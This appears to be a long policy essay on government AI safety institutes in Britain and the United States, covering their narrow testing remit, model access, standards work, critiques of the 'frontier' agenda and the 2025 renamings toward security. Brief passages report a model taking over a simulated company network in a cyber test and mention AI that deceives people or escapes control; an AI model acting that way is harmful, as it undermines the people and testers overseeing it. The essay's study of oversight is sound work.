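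The same episode also supports the company-first story. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI could not check how well the final safeguards held up because the version it had was misconfigured. At least for early access, the British institute needs the companies more than they need it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The outside testing that Anthropic cites for that generation of models' ability to speed up AI research came from METR.

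## The view that governments need their own testers with a narrow remit

Supporters of the institutes claim that a government is better off with its own testers, and that the testers do best with a short list of dangers and no power to punish anyone. They do not claim that companies can never refuse to work with the institutes. The case for having testers is stronger than the case for limiting them in these ways, which needs further assumptions that supporters do not always state.

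### Measuring before governing

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that even they did not always know what their models might become capable of. He wanted people inside government who could examine the models, and did not want to rush into regulation in the meantime. Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* highlighted his question about how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

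Officials who want to regulate a product have to know what it does. If only the manufacturer knows, they can believe or distrust its report but cannot correct it. Having outsiders check the product solves only part of the problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access.

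The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, makes a more general case in *National Institutions for AI Safety*. It presents the institutes as a response to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time a new technology's effects are known, the technology has become hard to steer. Testers who gather evidence early give a government some chance of learning the effects while it can still act on them.

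The British institute's comparison of open and closed models shows what such testers can offer. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister considering restrictions on a dangerous closed model could use this figure to estimate roughly how long they would help. But the models were already public, so a well-equipped university could have made the same comparison. Supporters have a stronger case for a state monopoly where testers need secret information. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, described testing frontier models before release as "an entirely new U.S. government capacity", according to the trade site MeriTalk.

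Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed with Sunak on the day of the speech. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak", because researchers had already done a great deal to explain how it works and to map its social and ethical risks. He was right about those risks, but a minister could not use the same research to find out whether next month's model would help somebody make a pathogen. The state-capacity argument therefore supports hiring testers but gives no reason to postpone laws against harms that researchers have already documented.

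### Leaving other harms to other regulators

Kelly explained how her institute's work would differ from that of existing regulators at a think-tank event in July 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Regulators already have authority to act when a bank uses AI to decide on a loan or an employer uses it to choose staff. Her institute would examine the frontier models underlying such uses. She argued that these models were so new and changed so fast that the work needed a nimble body that was not a regulator and could draw on expertise from across the government.

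The institutes' small staffs make this argument more persuasive. In early 2024 the British institute had two dozen researchers, and that autumn the American one had around a dozen staff. Teams of that size have to leave most things out. UK AISI said it had chosen risks that were "significant and plausible" and that it had the in-house skills, or could find a partner, to work on. Araujo and colleagues add that AI policy as a whole is too big for one small body, and that a group of agencies or a senior ministry could run it better.

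The division was less clear when the British institute began. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety to include psychological, social and economic harms, and listed discrimination among the subjects the institute would probably test. One of the institute's early experiments shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

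Nobody in this experiment is applying for a loan or a job, so the regulators in Kelly's example would have no reason to look at it. An equality or consumer regulator might examine it if it had staff who could run such a test, but such people are rare, which is partly why the institutes exist. The division of labour works only if other regulators have the authority and skill to cover what the institutes leave out, or if the institutes lend them specialists. The British founding paper mentioned technical support to other parts of government only as something the institute might offer. Whether this works in practice depends on what those regulators have since done about general-purpose models and what became of the institutes' own work on social harms.

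Araujo and colleagues report complaints about narrowness from two groups. Some researchers think that testing a model in isolation reveals too little about bias or about what happens once people use it in schools and offices. Some American interest groups object to the focus on safety itself, which they say will slow the country down in its competition with China. As a modest remedy, Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute publish its order of priorities and the criteria behind it. This would not satisfy either group, but it would let both dispute specific choices.

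### From tests to standards

A narrow remit still leaves room for several kinds of work. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a small expert workshop at Oxford, where participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate third parties. Araujo and colleagues show how evaluations connect an institute's research, standards and cooperation. Research produces better tests, a good test can become part of a standard, and governments that use the same test can compare their results.

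The study separates developing a standard (working out good practice and writing it down) from setting one (turning it into rules that others follow). The British institute develops standards and has left setting them to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute. The EU AI Office does both, because its standards support a law. The American institute fell in between. In July 2024 it published draft guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of their models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, none of them compulsory. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that the guidance might work anyway, because a bank's technology chief could read it and ask a supplier, "are you doing this?" Kelly agreed. If customers did this often enough, an institute could become an obligatory passage point for vocabulary without legal backing.

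Other bodies already write standards, and critics worry that the institutes will duplicate their work. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, describes the institutes as "state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions" that might still play an important part in international standards. Araujo and colleagues think the institutes can bring speed and expertise to standards organisations that are slow because they consult widely. However, wide consultation also gives those organisations their legitimacy.

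This account of how tests lead to action has a gap. Araujo and colleagues value evaluations because passing or failing one should trigger a response agreed in advance, but the British government wrote in 2023 that its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests. Somebody else then has to decide what response each result calls for, and so far that has mostly been the company.

### The case for having no powers

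A company might reasonably hesitate to show an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, to an inspector who could later fine it. A research body is easier to confide in. Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes are better placed to work with industry because other agencies handle regulation. The British institute accordingly described its work as "a secondary check".

Supporters also expect a body without powers to move faster. An agency that hands out money or penalties needs time-consuming procedures to show that it treats everyone fairly, whereas an institute that only publishes findings can change its tests in weeks. Such an institute may also be more likely to survive elections. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) draws on his ten months at the American institute, which Congress had never formally authorised and which was funded with "couch change" from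 its department's budget. He thought its focus on national security helped, because a Trump administration had as much reason as a Biden one to worry about biological weapons.

Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, says companies agreed to voluntary testing because they could tell the public that they were not evaluating themselves, and could point to an outside check by the government if something went badly wrong. He therefore doubts that the agreement was hard to negotiate. He also worried that people would mistake the institute for a safety certification agency, and says that he and his colleagues "were always at pains" to deny it. Raimondo, their own commerce secretary, made this harder in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*. She told the international network in November 2024 that nobody should release a system that governments cannot certify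 as safe, and a few sentences later that the institute was not a regulator.

Supporters have a more serious disagreement about how testing relates to regulation. In the same speech, Raimondo said that the institute's work would avoid "overly burdensome regulation", and that this was one reason industry had pushed for such bodies. British ministers had said in 2023 that testing would inform their regulatory framework. A company can welcome an institute as a way to avoid burdensome regulation and then oppose the law that its testing was supposed to inform. Araujo and colleagues report the fear that voluntary arrangements will weaken support for effective regulation. They also acknowledge a case for the opposite design, in which a single agency has both the expertise and the regulatory powers. Its rules might be technically sounder, and outside experts would know which body to approach.

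An institute without powers may also work best when another office in the same department has them. In 2024 a separate bureau of the Department of Commerce was preparing rules that would require companies to report on models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. Kelly's institute could be friendly to companies partly because the compulsion came from that bureau.

Even then, companies have to keep cooperating when they dislike the findings. A company benefits from learning about a hole in a safeguard, because it can fix the hole before criminals find it, but it would lose a great deal of money if a report found its model too dangerous to sell. A company that expects such a report can decline to take part. Reich said in March 2025 that, as far as he knew, no company had left the voluntary framework, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how companies would react to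 a finding like that. Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to keep a model from the British institute is one case to examine, and the limited access that Charnock and colleagues describe also suggests how much a company can withhold without openly refusing.

### One scale for several governments

Allen illustrated how measurement might help governments that disagree about how much risk to accept. If the European Union wants a model to score ten for safety and the United States is content with five, they can keep their different requirements as long as they agree on what the scores mean. Without that agreement, a company needs a separate compliance department for each jurisdiction. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns of this kind of patchwork if every government develops its own tests.

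Governments may disagree about what counts as a risk, but the example assumes that they disagree only about how much risk to accept. Araujo and colleagues describe a Chinese technical standard for testing generative AI that covers ethnic discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and "incitement to [...] overthrow the socialist system". It also calls on companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or helps to produce biological weapons. A British official could share a test for these long-term dangers, but not an overall safety score that also covers political content.

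The international network therefore has to choose whom to invite. Reich set out two designs for it. A network based on democracy and human rights would exclude China, while one based on open science would admit any government that wanted to take part. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes tiers, with full decision-making powers for countries that have an institute and lesser roles for everyone else.

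Secrecy is a bigger problem for this part of the argument than politics, because governments can't easily share the classified knowledge that gives them a reason to have their own testers. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, accepts this and recommends that the two leading institutes share some categories of information with the network, deliberately withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Members would then share a science of general methods, while the most sensitive results would stay at home or among close allies. That is still worth having, but it is less than a common scale. NIST also now instructs the American centre to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which other members may find hard to reconcile with a neutral science. The network's joint tests since that change are the best evidence of whether cooperation can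 continue under it.

### Whether measurable dangers are the important ones

Critics say the institutes test whatever is easy to test. Supporters reply that it makes sense to start with hacking and virology because a model either shows these skills on a well-designed task or does not, and their misuse could do enormous damage. The British government acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might have "fundamental limitations", and it also planned research into AI's diffuse, hard-to-measure effects on society.

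This justifies an order of work, but it does not show that the dangers at the top of the list are the worst ones. Measurability cannot have been the only criterion, because the career-advice experiment produced percentages as clear as any in a cyber test. Biology and hacking came ahead of it because of a judgement that a small chance of mass casualties matters more than a common pattern of unequal advice. Many people would agree with that judgement, but no test result can establish it, and a technical staff has no special authority to make it for everyone else.

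To check whether the list is right, it would help to know whether laboratory scores predict harm outside the laboratory, since a measurable skill that attackers never use is less urgent than it looks. It would also help to know how many of the recorded serious AI incidents an institute's tests could have anticipated.

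## The view that too few people drew the agenda, and drew it too narrowly

A small group of officials, researchers and company staff decided in 2023 that hacking and biology should come first. Critics object both to the decision and to how few people made it, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some want testers to study how hospitals and welfare offices use AI, while others want companies to stop building more powerful models.

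### Safe models in unsafe systems

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made an early version of this case in *Science*. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) they pointed out that large AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just given its taskforce £100 million. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda left critical questions unanswered. For both present and future dangers, they wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a technology together with the people and organisations around it. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Lazar helped run a meeting, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), that brought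 AI safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use what engineers learned from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to explain what a test of an AI model misses. They argue that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how all the parts of a system work together, including staff, incentives and maintenance. An accident can therefore happen even when every part meets its specification. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

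Their best AI example is a model for choosing which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs might have found nothing wrong.

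By this standard, an institute's results describe only a component. Kroll and colleagues accept that a model should be robust and well behaved, but deny that this establishes safety. The institutes similarly warn readers not to treat a result as approval. The Boeing case suggests that a warning may not be enough, because a company can cite a government test as reassurance about a use the testers never examined.

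Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, but this does not follow from the rest of their argument. An engineer protecting a power station has to know what an attacker's software can do, and the institutes are among the few bodies that measure it. The sociotechnical argument is a good reason to do other work alongside model testing, but little reason to stop testing.

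Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raises an objection that more testing would not resolve. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argues that software becomes unsafe once it is so complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do, because then nobody can sign off on its quality. Engineers call this the curse of flexibility. General-purpose models have this problem by design, so Dobbe calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. If he is right, safety work should focus on particular applications, where someone can specify what the software is for. But companies have already sold general-purpose models to many users, and someone still has to find out what those models can do.

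### The trouble with "frontier"

Frontier AI had two definitions by the time the institutes opened. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) tied the term to dangerous capabilities that could cause severe harm, although some of its authors would have preferred to define it by the attempt to develop new and broad capabilities. The other definition, used in the commitments that companies signed at Seoul, is relative and covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all adopted the term, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that the choice of terms can affect policy agendas, and notes that the Bletchley summit used "frontier AI" as its central term while the EU AI Act relies on "general-purpose AI".

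Both definitions have awkward consequences. The first makes a model a subject of policy because of what it might be able to do, before anyone looks at how people use it. Under the second, a model leaves the category once enough better models appear, even if millions of people still use it. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls the word very helpful, but it also warns against governing only the most advanced models.

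The word also helps the companies, because "dangerous" and "capable" describe the same property here, and a warning about a product is also praise for it. Dobbe expected certification or licensing to help the companies further, by letting them keep their products secret behind an official approval. He cited the Peanut Corporation of America, where the chief executive ordered staff to retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative, and nine people died. The institutes do not certify anything, so the comparison fits a licensing scheme better.

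Other critics object to the "frontier" metaphor. In American history a frontier was land open to be claimed, and Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) warns that the word could again give people permission to exploit others. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) argues for rejecting the term altogether.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends the focus on frontier models. Few firms build such models, so the law can keep track of them without a huge increase in state capacity. New abilities are also most likely to appear there first, when society is least prepared for them. Events have since supported this defence in the case of hacking. In 2023 Dobbe wrote that the only proof of superintelligence came from science fiction. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over the British institute's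 simulated company network. This is far from proving every forecast of the time, but it shows that the testers who concentrated on the most advanced models had picked a real danger.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* proposes looking ahead only as far as the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. Cyber-attacks by existing kinds of model fall well within that limit. It is harder to say whether truly transformative AI does, and much of the dispute over "hype" is about that question.

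### Shared funders, careers and ideas

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point to an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge, to explain how one set of concerns reached so many governments at once. The community grew up around the study of threats to human survival and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed and colleagues examine four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

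They ask the reader to imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, and takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks of AI. The student later notices that the same community increasingly shapes what policymakers think. In Callon's terms, much of the enrolment took place before any government had an institute. Money helped, and in 2022 a fund attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for many of the community's projects. The exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community kept growing. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some professors took such money to get out of a semester's teaching and never asked about the ideas behind it.

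Newer funding comes largely from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article also traces connections to the American centre through Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and founded the organisation from which METR grew before becoming the centre's head of safety. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

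The usual reply is that few people worked in the field for a decade, so the people who can test models will know one another. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Good faith gives some protection against favouritism, but it does little about a blind spot that everyone involved shares.

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them into the two fields by keyword and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. About 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two fields. But the communities do overlap, since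 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The study also left out preprints, where much safety research first appears.

These criticisms do not settle whether the community's claims are true. Who paid for a test does not affect whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Ahmed told Hendrix that instructions for bioweapons have been online since the internet began, so policies to stop AI from helping with them might change nothing. That is a factual claim about uplift, and the institutes' methods are a reasonable way to check it. The argument about a closed community is stronger where no test exists because the people who thought of the question lacked the money or position to pursue it.

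### Countries outside the circle

Ahmed made a related complaint about geography. She said other countries wanted to attend when Britain held a summit because governments that happen to have the companies and researchers can set the pace for everyone else. Researchers and officials elsewhere then spend their time on a definition of AI risk they did not write.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports that Africa did not yet have a dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety, despite calls for an institute and a regional taskforce. Yet some of the risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which argues for "right-sized" AI, concludes that "frontier" has no agreed definition. It lists definitions based on relative capability and on danger, along with a third view that the term is hype and moves attention from actual harms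 to doomsday scenarios. The framework is a proposal, and it is not yet clear how much of this scepticism India's own institute will share.

The fullest evidence comes from Galdon Clavell and Magaard's *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026). In 2019 and 2020, their AI auditing organisation, Eticas, examined a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children, which scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables. The auditors found that the system worked in practice as a poverty detector and often scored children unlike any in its training data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but it has never been published.

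Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty independent audits or assessments of algorithmic systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. By their count, only Kenya and Singapore represent the Global South in the institutes' network, whose members concentrate on frontier models.

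Eticas has an obvious interest in more audits, and parts of its paper should be read with care. The paper wrongly credits the International AI Safety Report to the network, for instance. But Eticas has a good answer to the argument that other regulators will deal with everyday harms. It says that rich countries have other layers of scrutiny beneath their institutes, while most poorer countries have none.

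However, adding tests to the British institute's list would not have helped those 3.9 million children, because the risk system was not a frontier model and the institute had no access to it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore address their main recommendation to development funders, which could require independent evaluation as a condition of funding.

### What "AI safety" should mean

Part of the dispute is about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that research belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Many safety researchers would agree if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often act on a narrower concept, treating work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Philosophers call the concept people believe they use the manifest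 concept, and the one that guides their decisions the operative concept.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the two through conceptual engineering, a method for working out which concept would best serve people's needs. The boundaries of a field affect who gets funding, who counts as an expert and whom governments invite to discuss the technology. Limiting the field to future catastrophes therefore excludes people who work on other harms from decisions before anyone has compared the harms. Under the broader concept, researchers and officials would have to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. It would also be clearer how much the work has in common, since a method for understanding a model's internal workings may reveal either deception or discrimination.

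They also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Dobbe and Kroll see safety engineering as the remedy, so critics of the narrow agenda disagree about what should replace it.

A government could accept the broad definition and still assign bias to one office and bioweapons to another, because defining a field does not determine what any single body must cover. But it would have to justify the split on grounds such as skills or cost, and could no longer say that bias is not a safety problem.

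Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, approach the same question by counting papers. They worry that equating safety with existential risk puts off researchers with other motives, misleads the public and creates resistance to safety measures. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They closed the search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. It produced 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by tracing papers related to 11 influential works. They kept 383 after screening titles and abstracts and then reading the full texts.

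They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that causes model errors, followed by a lack of monitoring. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would accept correction.

The review shows that plenty of peer-reviewed safety research deals with ordinary engineering faults. It cannot show how dominant the fear of catastrophe was, because it left out most preprints and all of the web forums where people discuss that fear most. The search term "robust" also favours papers about messy data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh removed papers that dealt with only one field of application, so they would probably have excluded a study of one hospital's software. Their conception of safety is broad but still mostly about models.

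American officials had used the broad sense of "safety" before the institutes existed. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* included independent audits and protection from discrimination under the heading of safety. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then vice president, spoke of the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this speech tied policy to the goal of "safe AI".

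Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, develop that suspicion into a theory. They draw on actor-network theory and call safety a "decoy", because a few companies and financiers go on accumulating data centres, money and political influence while scholars and officials debate technical details. They argue that critics who join the debate help to build the market they oppose. On this view, someone who campaigns for an institute to add bias tests has already accepted the institute's role. The theory is hard to test, since it counts both praise and criticism as enrolment. But it does draw attention to who owns the industry, which no list of model risks would include.

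### Objections to the British renaming

The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics made several complaints about the change. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the most familiar one, that the institute was dropping its focus on bias.

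The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a different criticism through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked with the British taskforce in 2023. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* does not mention bias. It concentrates on the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and on the use of frontier models in defence. Such models have cyber vulnerabilities, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate this, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear the systems too early. The statement calls for independent evaluation of the kind used for safety-critical systems, insulated from partnerships with industry, so testing for more kinds of harm would not be enough if the testers still depended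 on the companies.

People who want less attention to risk can also complain that the agenda is too narrow. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) criticised the institute's focus on "narrow AI risk" and proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

### Those who want development to stop

People who worry most about losing control of AI complain that nobody has to act on the institutes' test results. They have little reason to complain that the institutes ignore the subject, since the British one has tested for signs of it from early on. Roytburg and Miller summarise the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as being that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction. Anyone who believes this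 will see little value in measuring the next model more precisely unless somebody can prevent the one after it, which the institutes cannot do. Worse, a government tester may make AI development look supervised, and so lend legitimacy to work it has no power to stop.

To correct the agenda, they want a halt to AI development. Protest groups such as PauseAI have taken up that cause, and PauseAI's American founder spoke at a "Stop the AI Race" demonstration, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Some critics from the ethics side would join them, and Roytburg and Miller note that the 2023 call for a research moratorium had broad support in both the ethics and safety communities. But the alliance is limited because the two sides have different goals. New laws could give a campaigner against unfair welfare algorithms everything they wanted while companies kept training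 larger models, and that outcome would hardly matter to someone who expects extinction.

It is also uncertain whether testing reassures people. The British institute's results for Mythos Preview gave the public a reason for alarm that the developer's claims alone might not have.

### Whether a broader remit would help

Defenders of a narrow agenda reply that an institute that also covered hiring, welfare and schools would have to spread its few specialists thinly or recruit staff with different expertise. Roytburg and Miller describe a related objection, which they call the scoping argument, that engineers often cannot turn calls for justice or inclusion into changes to a model.

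The British career-advice experiment measured a social harm, but it tested a model on invented teenagers, so by Kroll's standard it was one more component test. To find out what such a model does in a real school, researchers would have to spend months there, with access to staff and records. The institutes could easily add bias scores, but these should not satisfy the sociotechnical critics. The fieldwork that would satisfy them is also the work most likely to stretch a small technical team.

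Defenders also say that existing harms have other advocates, which is true in some places. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counts 1,770 papers published by the two main AI ethics conferences between 2018 and mid-2025. A British government survey in 2024 found 524 firms selling services that check or assure AI systems. But advocates are limited in what they can do without access to the systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about people. It was refused access and published its methods and human rights findings instead.

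A strict division of labour causes a further problem even where both sides have money and access. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the ethics papers with 1,780 on safety and found that researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. If one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment, each can assume that the other is dealing with these shared problems.

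## The view that national security and national advantage come first

Critics of the narrow agenda wanted the institutes to study more kinds of harm. In 2025 the British and American governments instead dropped "safety" from the institutes' names and described their work as protecting the country and, more openly in the United States, as helping it outcompete others.

The best argument for this view starts from what people already expect a state to do. Governments were keeping weapons from their enemies and spies out of their communications long before language models existed, and they have police forces, intelligence agencies and military laboratories to do it. An official who wants to test whether a model can break into a power company's network does not first have to persuade anyone that such break-ins are the government's business. There is also usually a criminal gang or hostile state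 to stop, so the government can act on the result as well as publish it.

Bias is harder for a government institute to test for because political parties disagree about what it is. Academic critics mostly mean unequal treatment, as when a health-care model underestimated the needs of Black patients. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements an order that keeps federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". An institute that published bias scores would have to choose between these meanings, and could lose its funding when the other party won an election. By contrast, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought the American institute was important. Security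 work is therefore easier to defend politically, whether or not it prevents more harm.

### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, would set up a team on criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

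Ten days later, in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said his department was dealing with those subjects through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for discrimination. He also said that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He had a point, because anyone who measures bias has to define it first, and a minister may not want a technical team to do that for the whole country. Kyle also told the Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he cited no evidence.

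Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is true of the work on weapons and hacking, but it leaves out the early plan to test for discrimination and the career-advice experiment.

In Callon's terms, Kyle was offering a new problematisation and presenting it as the old one. The 2023 version concerned a government that did not understand the models, while his concerned citizens whom criminals or hostile states might attack with AI. Police and intelligence officers therefore joined the computer scientists as experts, and the solution came to include stopping attackers as well as testing. Kyle did keep one danger that involves no attacker when he warned Parliament, citing the International AI Safety Report, that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

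In Britain, national advantage meant growth. Kyle argued that the country could not take the opportunities of AI without reducing its risks, and he hoped the institute would make people confident enough to use the technology. On the same day, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services. Meyer (2025) reported the agreement and the institute's new name together in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but the institute would now be testing the models of a company that its own ministers were courting.

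Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of AI, was disappointed by what he saw as a turn from safety to national security. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he connected the new name with Britain's refusal to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. The British institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to cover almost any danger.

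### The United States, June 2025

The American institute was in more danger. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, JD Vance, the vice president, said at the Paris summit that the future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". TechCrunch reported that week that the institute's biggest concern was being dismantled. It then narrowly avoided large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. On 29 May 2025, Axios reported that it would soon become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

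In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick objected mainly to "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. In the same statement, he gave the centre a national security mission. It would test for "demonstrable risks", look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, assess the state of international competition, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

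In Lutnick's account, the threatened party was the American AI industry, which faced both regulators and foreign rivals. The experts were government scientists who would work with companies on voluntary standards, and the solution was to keep American products secure and ahead of their rivals. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not explicitly exclude bias. But his emphasis on demonstrable risks gave low priority to dangers that people predict but cannot yet demonstrate, such as losing control of a future model.

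Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. A statement in MacKenzie's article welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. MacKenzie's article is more accurate about the tests themselves, which still covered hacking, biology and chemistry, but Carvao better describes the government's new stated reasons for running them and the new duties concerning foreign systems.

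### How Mythos changed American policy

On his first day back in office, Donald Trump rescinded the previous president's AI order, which required companies to give the government the results of their own safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that White House officials scrambled to understand what it could do. They began to consider going further than the rescinded order had.

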